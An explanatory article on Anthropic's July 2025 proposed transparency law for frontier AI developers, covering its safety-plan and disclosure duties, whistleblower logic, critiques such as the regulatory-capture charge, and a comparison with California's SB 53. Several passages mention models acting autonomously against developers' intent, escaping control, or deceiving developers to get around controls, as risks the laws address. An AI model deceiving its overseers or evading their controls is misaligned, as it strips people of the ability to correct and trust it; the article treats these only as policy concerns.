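# Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework for frontier AI developers

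## What did Anthropic propose in July 2025?

Anthropic's transparency framework is a proposal for a law on the most capable artificial intelligence models. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published it on 7 July 2025 as a blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page outline, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The law would require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and to publish test results whenever they release a model. It would make lying about compliance illegal, but would leave the contents of the plan almost entirely to each company.

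Anthropic meant the framework to work at the federal, state or international level. Axios, which reported it the same day, called transparency a "light-touch" approach and noted that the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules. The outline consists of headings and short clauses and doesn't define several important words, so a legislature would have to settle a lot before anyone could enforce it.

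### Frontier models and voluntary safety plans

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because developers have made models more capable mostly by using more of it. *Data on AI Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises every year. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples.

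Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a two followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4 and about 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, roughly twenty times as many. Around the middle of 2025, Epoch knew of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Many of these figures are rough because developers often don't disclose the details. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, "speculative".

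When a developer releases a model, it may also publish a system card, a document that summarises how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it applied. Developers often also have a longer-lived general plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the first version took effect on 19 September 2023, and version 2.2 was in force when the company made its proposal. At the time, the policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to move to stricter security and stricter controls on use.

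Other companies have similar plans: Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such documents, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts. All of this was voluntary, so a company could stop at any time. Anthropic wrote that one purpose of the proposed law was to stop companies from withdrawing these disclosures as their models became more powerful.

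### Which companies the law would cover

Under the outline, a legislature would decide which companies are covered using a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and spending on research and development (R&D). A cutoff in either annual revenue or total R&D spending would exempt start-ups and very small companies.

The outline sets no numerical thresholds. In the blog post, Anthropic gave examples from its internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It invited start-ups to comment on the thresholds and recommended that lawmakers review them periodically.

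It is also unclear whether the "or" in the blog post means that passing either cutoff brings a company in, or whether it offers lawmakers two alternatives. The choice would matter for a lab that has no product yet and earns almost nothing but spends $2 billion a year on research, because only a spending cutoff would cover it. A year later, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) was more definite. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

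### The Secure Development Framework

Before deploying a model, a covered company would have to "develop and follow" a Secure Development Framework (SDF), Anthropic's name for a written safety plan like an RSP. The plan would have to explain how the company assesses and mitigates "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. The outline contains no test of what is unreasonable, so the company would make that judgement itself, at least at first.

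The framework's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The second covers models that cause significant harm by acting autonomously, against the intent of their developers and users. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. By comparison, SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted in September 2025, requires more than 50 people dead or injured or more than $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by the model-testing organisation METR (2026).

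On a natural reading, the wording about autonomy excludes harm that a model causes by doing what its user intended. If a criminal tells a model to empty a thousand bank accounts and it does so, the theft would fall outside the definition, however large it is.

The outline then sets seven minimum standards. The company must:

1. identify the model or models that the plan applies to;
2. describe how it will assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, its capability evaluations (tests of what a model is able to do) and its mitigations;
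3. address how it will modify the plan;
4. identify a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying the plan out;
5. describe how employees can raise concerns about the plan, and what protects them from retaliation;
6. confirm separately, before deploying a frontier model, that it has implemented the plan;
7. keep copies of the plan and its updates for at least five years.

Most of the framework's requirements are administrative. Only the requirement to describe risk assessment and mitigation addresses safety directly, and a company meets it by describing what it intends to do. The framework does not list tests that every company must run or set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Anthropic's stated reason was that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

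The proposal also doesn't limit how a company may change its plan, as long as the plan covers the process for changing it. Anthropic has since changed its own policy, rewriting it completely in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### What companies would have to publish

A covered company would post its current SDF on a public website that it runs. It would also publish a system card, or something similar, when it deploys a new model or gives an existing model a substantial new capability. The card would summarise the testing procedures, the results and the mitigations that the SDF required. The company would also publicly certify that it had complied with the SDF.

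xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, observed that the company did not appear to have published any safety information about the model. Anthropic's framework would have required xAI to publish a system card on the day of release, assuming the company was above the size cutoffs.

A company would not have to publish a system card until it deployed the model, so outsiders would get the test results and access to the model at the same time. It would not need a card for a model it used only internally.

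Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. They would have to briefly identify each redaction and justify it. "Confidential business information" could cover a lot, and Anthropic left it off the equivalent list in its 2026 framework. The outline also does not provide for any official to see the unredacted text, so in practice readers would have to trust the company's justification.

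### Enforcement and the protection of whistleblowers

Anthropic's outline covers enforcement in three lines. The law would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with the SDF. It would authorise the attorney general to seek civil penalties for material violations, and give companies a 30-day right to cure, which is time to correct a violation before they can be penalised. The outline doesn't specify the size of the penalties or propose a new agency.

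The blog post presents the ban on false statements as a way to protect whistleblowers, which is hard to understand without some knowledge of American employment law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that by default no federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. There are separate statutes for some industries, and the states have their own. The most important for AI is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether internally or to a government agency.

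Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), only a few states protect reports of danger as such. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold, two lawyers at LawAI, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so they doubt that an employee who lost their job for telling the government would have any legal recourse.

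Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance with its SDF, so an employee who reported such a lie would be reporting a violation of law. California's existing statute, section 1102.5, would then protect that employee without a new whistleblower law. Because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, the protection would apply in California even if Congress rather than the state passed the framework.

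The protection covers only what the ban covers. It would not help an employee who thinks a plan is dangerously weak but knows the company is following it. It may not even help in Bullock and Arnold's case, since the outline does not require an SDF to deal with cyberattacks, and a lie about a test outside the SDF is arguably not a lie about compliance with it. Employees in other states would depend on whatever protection their own state offers. LawAI also warns that companies can use broad nondisclosure agreements to neutralise a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable, which the outline does not do.

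The SDF must also describe the company's internal channels for raising concerns and its protections from retaliation. The outline does not outlaw retaliation. If a company promised in its SDF not to retaliate against whistleblowers and then fired one, it would have broken its own plan, and the consequences would depend on how the proposal treats companies that do that. When Anthropic restated the proposal in December 2025, it added that punishing employees who raise concerns about violations should be an explicit violation of law.

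### An example with two labs

Harrow and Linden are two invented companies, both large enough to have duties under the law. Harrow has a demanding SDF, in which it promises to run a month-long trial before every release to test whether the model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. A competitor is about to launch, so Harrow skips the trial, releases its model and certifies that it has complied with the SDF.

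Linden promises much less in its SDF. Its staff will ask the model fifty questions about pathogens and, if it answers too many, add a filter that blocks the most obvious requests. Biosecurity experts have a low opinion of both steps. Linden runs the test, gets a worrying score, adds the filter, reports all of this in the system card and truthfully certifies that it has complied.

Harrow has broken the law because it knows its certificate is false. The attorney general could seek a penalty, and section 1102.5 would protect a Californian employee who reported the missing trial. Linden very probably has not broken the law, even if its model is more dangerous. A prosecutor might argue that Linden's plan is too thin to describe how the company mitigates unreasonable risk, but the outline sets no standard for judging the plan. Linden instead faces criticism from anyone who reads its documents.

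Now suppose that Harrow forgot the trial and admitted this on its website. Harrow would have failed to follow its plan without lying about it, and the two documents treat this failure differently. The outline uses the words "develop and follow", which suggest that the failure is itself a violation. Anthropic's blog post says only that developers should "have" an SDF, and that enforcement should focus on labs guilty of "purposeful misconduct". *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), published that month in the newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, took the outline to mean that companies must follow their own guidelines. That seems the better reading, but a legislature would need to make the requirement explicit, as California did in SB 53. METR notes that under that law, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million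 per violation.

Small failures of this sort have happened. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its RSP, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. If the outline had been law, these would have been departures from the plan, and their consequences would have depended on whether they were "material", a word the outline also doesn't define.

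The outline's right to cure makes no exception for deliberate lies, so Harrow might be able to run its trial within the 30 days, correct its certificate and pay nothing, even though the public had already been using an untested model.

### What the outline leaves out

Under the proposal, developers would not have to tell any authority about accidents, such as a model escaping their control, or about the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The proposal also does not require outside audits, so each company would test its own model and certify its own compliance. No regulator would approve an SDF before it took effect, and no official could delay or stop a release, even if the developer described a grave danger in the system card.

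The framework does not name cyberattacks as a risk. Its wording on autonomous harm might cover a model that broke into computer systems on its own, but it would not cover one that hacked on a user's instructions.

Other texts that week already included some of these elements. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 as amended on 8 July listed cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities and gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to Transformer, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in final form on 10 July, also listed cyber risks and required reports of serious incidents. Anthropic had presented its proposal as an interim step while governments, industry and researchers worked out proper standards. Its June 2026 framework covered incident reports, independent evaluators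 and offensive cyber operations, and included options for letting a government agency block a model.

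## Why ask for disclosure instead of prescribed standards, and only from the largest developers?

Anthropic gave four main reasons for its approach. Methods of testing AI models go out of date too fast to write into law. Companies that publish safety information voluntarily can stop. Published information helps lawmakers judge whether they need to regulate further. Small companies pose less risk and would struggle more with the paperwork. People at Anthropic had been making parts of this case since 2021, and in 2024 the company asked for more than disclosure.

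### Earlier proposals by Clark and Anthropic

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early version of the argument in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments knew too little about AI to govern it well and that new uses kept catching them off guard. They wanted governments themselves to measure AI systems continuously. One precedent they cited was Gender Shades, a 2018 project that tested commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM changed its system in response, but the project was a one-off. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without government monitoring, surprised officials would pass hurried and badly informed laws, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

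The 2025 framework starts from the same lack of information but has companies do the measuring. Whittlestone and Clark had imagined officials testing products that any customer could buy, without access to a developer's internal information. A developer can test a model before release and knows much more about it, so its disclosures could be more informative. But the developer also chooses the tests, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark warned about in 2021.

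Anthropic's next proposal came out of the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. In October, after Newsom vetoed the bill, the company published *The case for targeted regulation*, which called for transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and simplicity. Anthropic argued that incentives were needed because, under transparency alone, companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It also wanted some way to verify what companies published.

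The July 2025 outline kept transparency and simplicity. It dropped the incentives, except for any pressure that publicity creates, and replaced verification with self-certification and a ban on lying.

Jack Clark was Anthropic's head of policy when it published the outline, but the outline names no author, so his part in drafting it is unknown. Twelve days earlier, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without getting safety right. He made his most direct plea for disclosure that October. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, urged people worried about misaligned AI systems to make companies like his own disclose more, writing that they should "force us to publish details on this". He expected a crisis of some kind and wanted a transparency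 regime in place before it came.

### The federal moratorium

In the spring of 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. His main reason, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off".

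The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in early July, and Anthropic published its framework within days. The framework was well timed because states were free to legislate again, Congress had no rule of its own, and either could adopt the outline. The White House was less receptive. It released its AI Action Plan later that month, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic regretted that the plan had not done more on transparency.

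A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave a political reason that the July post had left out. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense. He said measures such as transparency laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". The framework was therefore based partly on Anthropic's judgement of what was politically achievable. This helps to explain why the four public reasons are stronger arguments against rigid rules than against rules that are demanding but flexible.

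### Do tests go out of date too fast?

Anthropic's 2024 post contains good evidence that tests of AI models become outdated quickly. On SWE-bench, a set of real-world coding problems, the best score that Anthropic cites rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to the human expert score of 81.2%. Once most new models do well on a test, it no longer shows which are more capable. A statute that relied on either benchmark would soon have needed amending.

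Amodei's second argument came from experience. He told KQED in September 2025 that the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would have been too rigid, and his 2026 essay says that Anthropic had repeatedly run into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He argues that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

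All this is a reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no standards at all, because a legislature can impose a general duty and let an agency update the details. Anthropic itself described such options in 2024, saying regulators could name the threats that every safety plan must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the rest to companies. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory testing even though it still called the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young", mainly because its view of the danger had changed.

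Poor tests are also a problem for disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI development, notes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. A system card that reports reassuring results from a bad test could mislead readers. But if the summary is detailed enough, outside experts can at least see which test a company used and criticise it.

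### Would companies stop publishing?

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that without the law, labs with increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September. Careful testing takes time and publishing a worrying result invites bad press, so a developer that skips both can release sooner and look safer. A legal duty on every large developer would remove that advantage.

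The letter names no company that had cut back, so this was a forecast. The closest evidence from the time is xAI's release of Grok 4 without any apparent safety documentation, but that shows a competitor declining to adopt the practice rather than abandoning it. The proposed remedy is also partial, because a company would have to keep publishing a plan but could weaken its contents under competitive pressure.

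### Would disclosure give lawmakers the evidence they need?

In its July post, Anthropic acknowledged that people disagree about whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks. It argued that safety plans and system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. California's Working Group, the experts Newsom commissioned after his veto, reasoned similarly. The Assembly committee quotes their comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their products than anyone else does.

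Anthropic's outline does not say what finding would justify stricter rules, so a legislature could read alarming system cards for years without acting. Companies would also have to report only on the risks that the law covers, so lawmakers might not learn about others. In 2026, Amodei's chief example of why the dangers had become undeniable was the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer security. The 2025 outline did not name cyberattacks as a risk. That omission supports his point that lists drawn up in advance miss things, but the point also applies to Anthropic's own short list.

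### Is company size a good guide to risk?

Anthropic limits the framework to the largest developers partly for practical reasons. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024, so few small companies can do it and the ones that do are easy to identify. Hiring a lawyer and a team of testers to comply would also take a far larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's.

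The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to SB 53's use of developer size to decide which companies to cover. In a joint letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled those of much larger developers. They could also quote the Working Group, which cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general properties because many small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had raised a related worry that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

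The objection is strong against a revenue cutoff, since a company's sales are a poor guide to what its model can do. Research spending is a better guide, but a cutoff based on it would still miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities, and such models become more likely as training becomes more efficient. The trade groups' alternative of regulating by model risk is also difficult, because officials would first need mature tests to measure the risk of every developer's models, including those of small companies. SB 53 compromises by placing light duties on anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold and fuller duties on those who also have high revenue.

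The three groups also thought the bill too harsh. They complained of a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The $1 million is a maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Anthropic's outline was more lenient than SB 53, giving companies 30 days to correct violations where the bill gave none. The groups also did not want companies to have to justify their redactions, an objection that would apply to the outline too. But without a justification, a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing test result.

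### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of it when replying to Clark's post about his October essay. Sacks said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

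Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, but Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that his firm had invested in it.

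The exemption for small developers answers most of the charge as Sacks made it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the direct costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and a law that exempts start-ups would be a poor way to harm them. The trade groups complained that SB 53 exempted small developers.

Anthropic would still have some advantage. A growing lab would take on the duties when it crossed the cutoff, while competing with far larger companies. One cutoff Anthropic suggested was $100 million in annual revenue, one seventieth of the $7 billion annual rate that Amodei reported for Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic would also have less to change than a rival that published nothing. Amodei told KQED that the testing and openness SB 53 required were things "that Anthropic actually already does". But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar policies, so the extra burden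 would fall mainly on large companies that had chosen not to publish. Anthropic would also lose something, because openness would no longer set it apart. It had a modest interest in the law, but that does not show that the law is bad.

The charge has more force against Anthropic's later proposals. By August 2026 the company wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. After Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast that month, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller competitors. Sacks then dismissed an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) concedes that big restaurant chains probably cope with regulation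 more easily than small ones, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model. Anyone who suspected in 2025 that disclosure would lead to stricter demands was right, although Anthropic had said openly that the evidence might justify them.

### State laws and the Commerce Clause

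Sacks also argued that separate state laws would create a "patchwork" that would slow American companies in their race with China. Nolan reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". A patchwork was a real prospect. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, New York's legislature had by September 2025 passed a bill with fines of up to $30 million that gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

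Anthropic agreed that one federal law would be better, but disagreed with Sacks about what should happen in the meantime. Sacks wanted to keep the states from acting, while Anthropic had argued since 2024 that they should serve as a backstop and that a federal law could later override state laws. On China, Amodei replied that selling advanced American chips to Chinese companies threatened America's lead much more than one state law for the largest developers did. His reply partly changes the subject, but a duty to publish documents is also unlikely to slow a large developer much.

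In September 2025, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills risked violating the Commerce Clause. The clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have long read it as also limiting state laws that burden such trade. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that a state may punish harmful uses of AI within its borders, but that regulating the national market in AI models is up to Congress.

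A state transparency law has a fairly good defence against the objection that it burdens interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The law did not discriminate against outsiders, and the justices refused to strike it down merely because it had large effects elsewhere. A disclosure rule that treats Californian and other developers alike looks similar, and a developer can publish one safety plan for readers in every state. Courts can still weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, so a state that prescribed how companies must build their models would have a weaker defence. If Congress adopted Anthropic's framework, the objection would not apply, because the Commerce Clause empowers Congress to regulate interstate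 trade.

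## How much of the proposal ended up in California's SB 53?

SB 53 contains the core of Anthropic's proposal. California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan of their own design, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and not mislead anyone about either. The law also requires some things the proposal didn't, such as incident reports, and omits others, such as time for developers to correct violations. Anthropic's influence on the law is harder to show. A legislative committee linked one number in the bill to the company, and lawmakers replaced that number two months later.

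### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and its 2024 predecessor, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused deaths or endangered public safety could have faced a fine of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, rising to 30% for repeat offences.

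In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He asked a Working Group to gather that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

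The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 (Governor Newsom's office, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025) and the final report on 17 June. Under the motto "trust but verify", it wanted companies to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders to check their work. It also recommended a system for reporting incidents and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangers that break no law. The report endorsed no particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledges in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

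SB 53 was a much smaller bill in spring 2025. An April analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee describes only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that some safety advocates were disappointed because the bill had dropped SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements. But Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* reported on 28 March 2025 that Wiener already intended to shape the bill around the Working Group's findings.

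Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, the day after Anthropic published its outline. The amended bill required anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and to tell the attorney general about serious incidents. It had no revenue threshold and left the size of the fines blank.

On 16 July the Assembly committee unanimously approved the bill with further amendments. These limited it to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue, required yearly outside audits from 2030, and set fines of up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations. A company would have had 30 days to fix a first violation of the mildest kind. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California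 Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which included:

- raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- dropping the audits;
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- ending the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
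- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- letting companies report on the risks of models they use internally in confidence, instead of publicly.

A Politico Pro headline described these amendments as having "apparent input from OpenAI, others". KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* links to that story.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, on 8 September, and was the first large AI company to do so. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on technical mandates. It also worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Wiener had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update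 the bill's scope, so Anthropic was partly asking for things that the September amendments had taken out. Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had "long said we would prefer a federal standard" but supported the bill in the absence of one (AI News, *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*).

The Senate accepted the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed the bill despite the concessions, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* noted.

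### The outline and the law compared

The right-hand column follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The last two rows have no counterpart in Anthropic's outline.

| | Anthropic's outline | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier developers above a cutoff in revenue or R&D spending; no figures | Basic duties for anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; full duties if revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
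| Catastrophic risk | CBRN threats, and significant harm from models acting against the intent of developers and users | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving CBRN help, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it; seven minimum standards, including a responsible officer | Publish and follow it; ten topics, including cybersecurity and internal use; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
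| Release documents | System card with tests, results and mitigations; public certificate of compliance | Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators; no certificate |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, confidential business information, public safety, model security; company must justify them | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties; company must justify them and keep the full text for five years |
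| False statements | Ban covers compliance with the plan | Ban also covers catastrophic risk and how the company manages it; exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law, plus a description of internal channels in the plan | Ban on retaliation against safety staff who report violations or serious dangers; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Penalties | Civil penalties for material violations; no amount | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
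| Right to cure | 30 days | None |
| Incident reports (added) | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal use (added) | None | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |

SB 53 bans a wider range of false statements than the proposal does. A company also breaks the law if it materially misleads people about how dangerous its model is, whatever its plan says about testing.

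The whistleblower rules also fill two gaps in the outline. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, and a company can't use a contract to stop such a report. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations.

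Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the September amendments limited what companies must report. Under the July text, any theft of a frontier model's weights was a critical safety incident. Under the final law, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to tell California that foreign spies had stolen its best model. Even if nobody is hurt, however, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls when the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

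The summaries of internal risks go to the same office. The public will not see them, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act.

SB 53 covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic's outline did not name, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The same condition applies to theft. Unlike the outline, SB 53 could therefore cover a model that robbed banks on a criminal's orders, if it worked alone and the losses passed $1 billion. A cyberattack in which a hacker supervised the model at every step would probably fall outside both the outline and the law. The July version of the bill had also covered models that assisted in a cyberattack.

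### Two companies below the revenue threshold

Suppose two companies, Calder and Wexley, have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each year, Calder earns $120 million and spends $300 million on research. Wexley earns $40 million but spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research.

Calder has more than $100 million in revenue and Wexley spends more than $1 billion on R&D, so both pass the size cutoffs that Anthropic suggested in July 2025, if passing either one is enough. A legislature that adopted those figures would require both companies to publish a safety plan and system cards.

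Under SB 53, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue is not a "large frontier developer", so it needs no safety plan and doesn't have to publish risk assessments. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine a smaller developer under that section for hiding an incident.

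The bill's 8 July version would have covered both Calder and Wexley because coverage depended only on computing power. After the 16 July amendments, it would have covered only Calder. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover Wexley because of its research spending, but not Calder.

Wexley is the more worrying omission, because a company can spend years building powerful models before it sells much. WIRED names Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as companies that have raised billions of dollars but earn far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Any of them could be in Wexley's position if it trained a large enough model. A rich company's subsidiary would not be left out this way, because SB 53 also counts its affiliates' revenue.

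### Did Anthropic influence the law?

The outline and the law are similar, but not necessarily because one influenced the other. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that publishing safety plans was already an established practice among the major developers. Anyone trying to make that practice compulsory would have written something like SB 53. The law lacks the more distinctive parts of Anthropic's outline, such as the responsible officer, the public certificate and the cutoff based on R&D.

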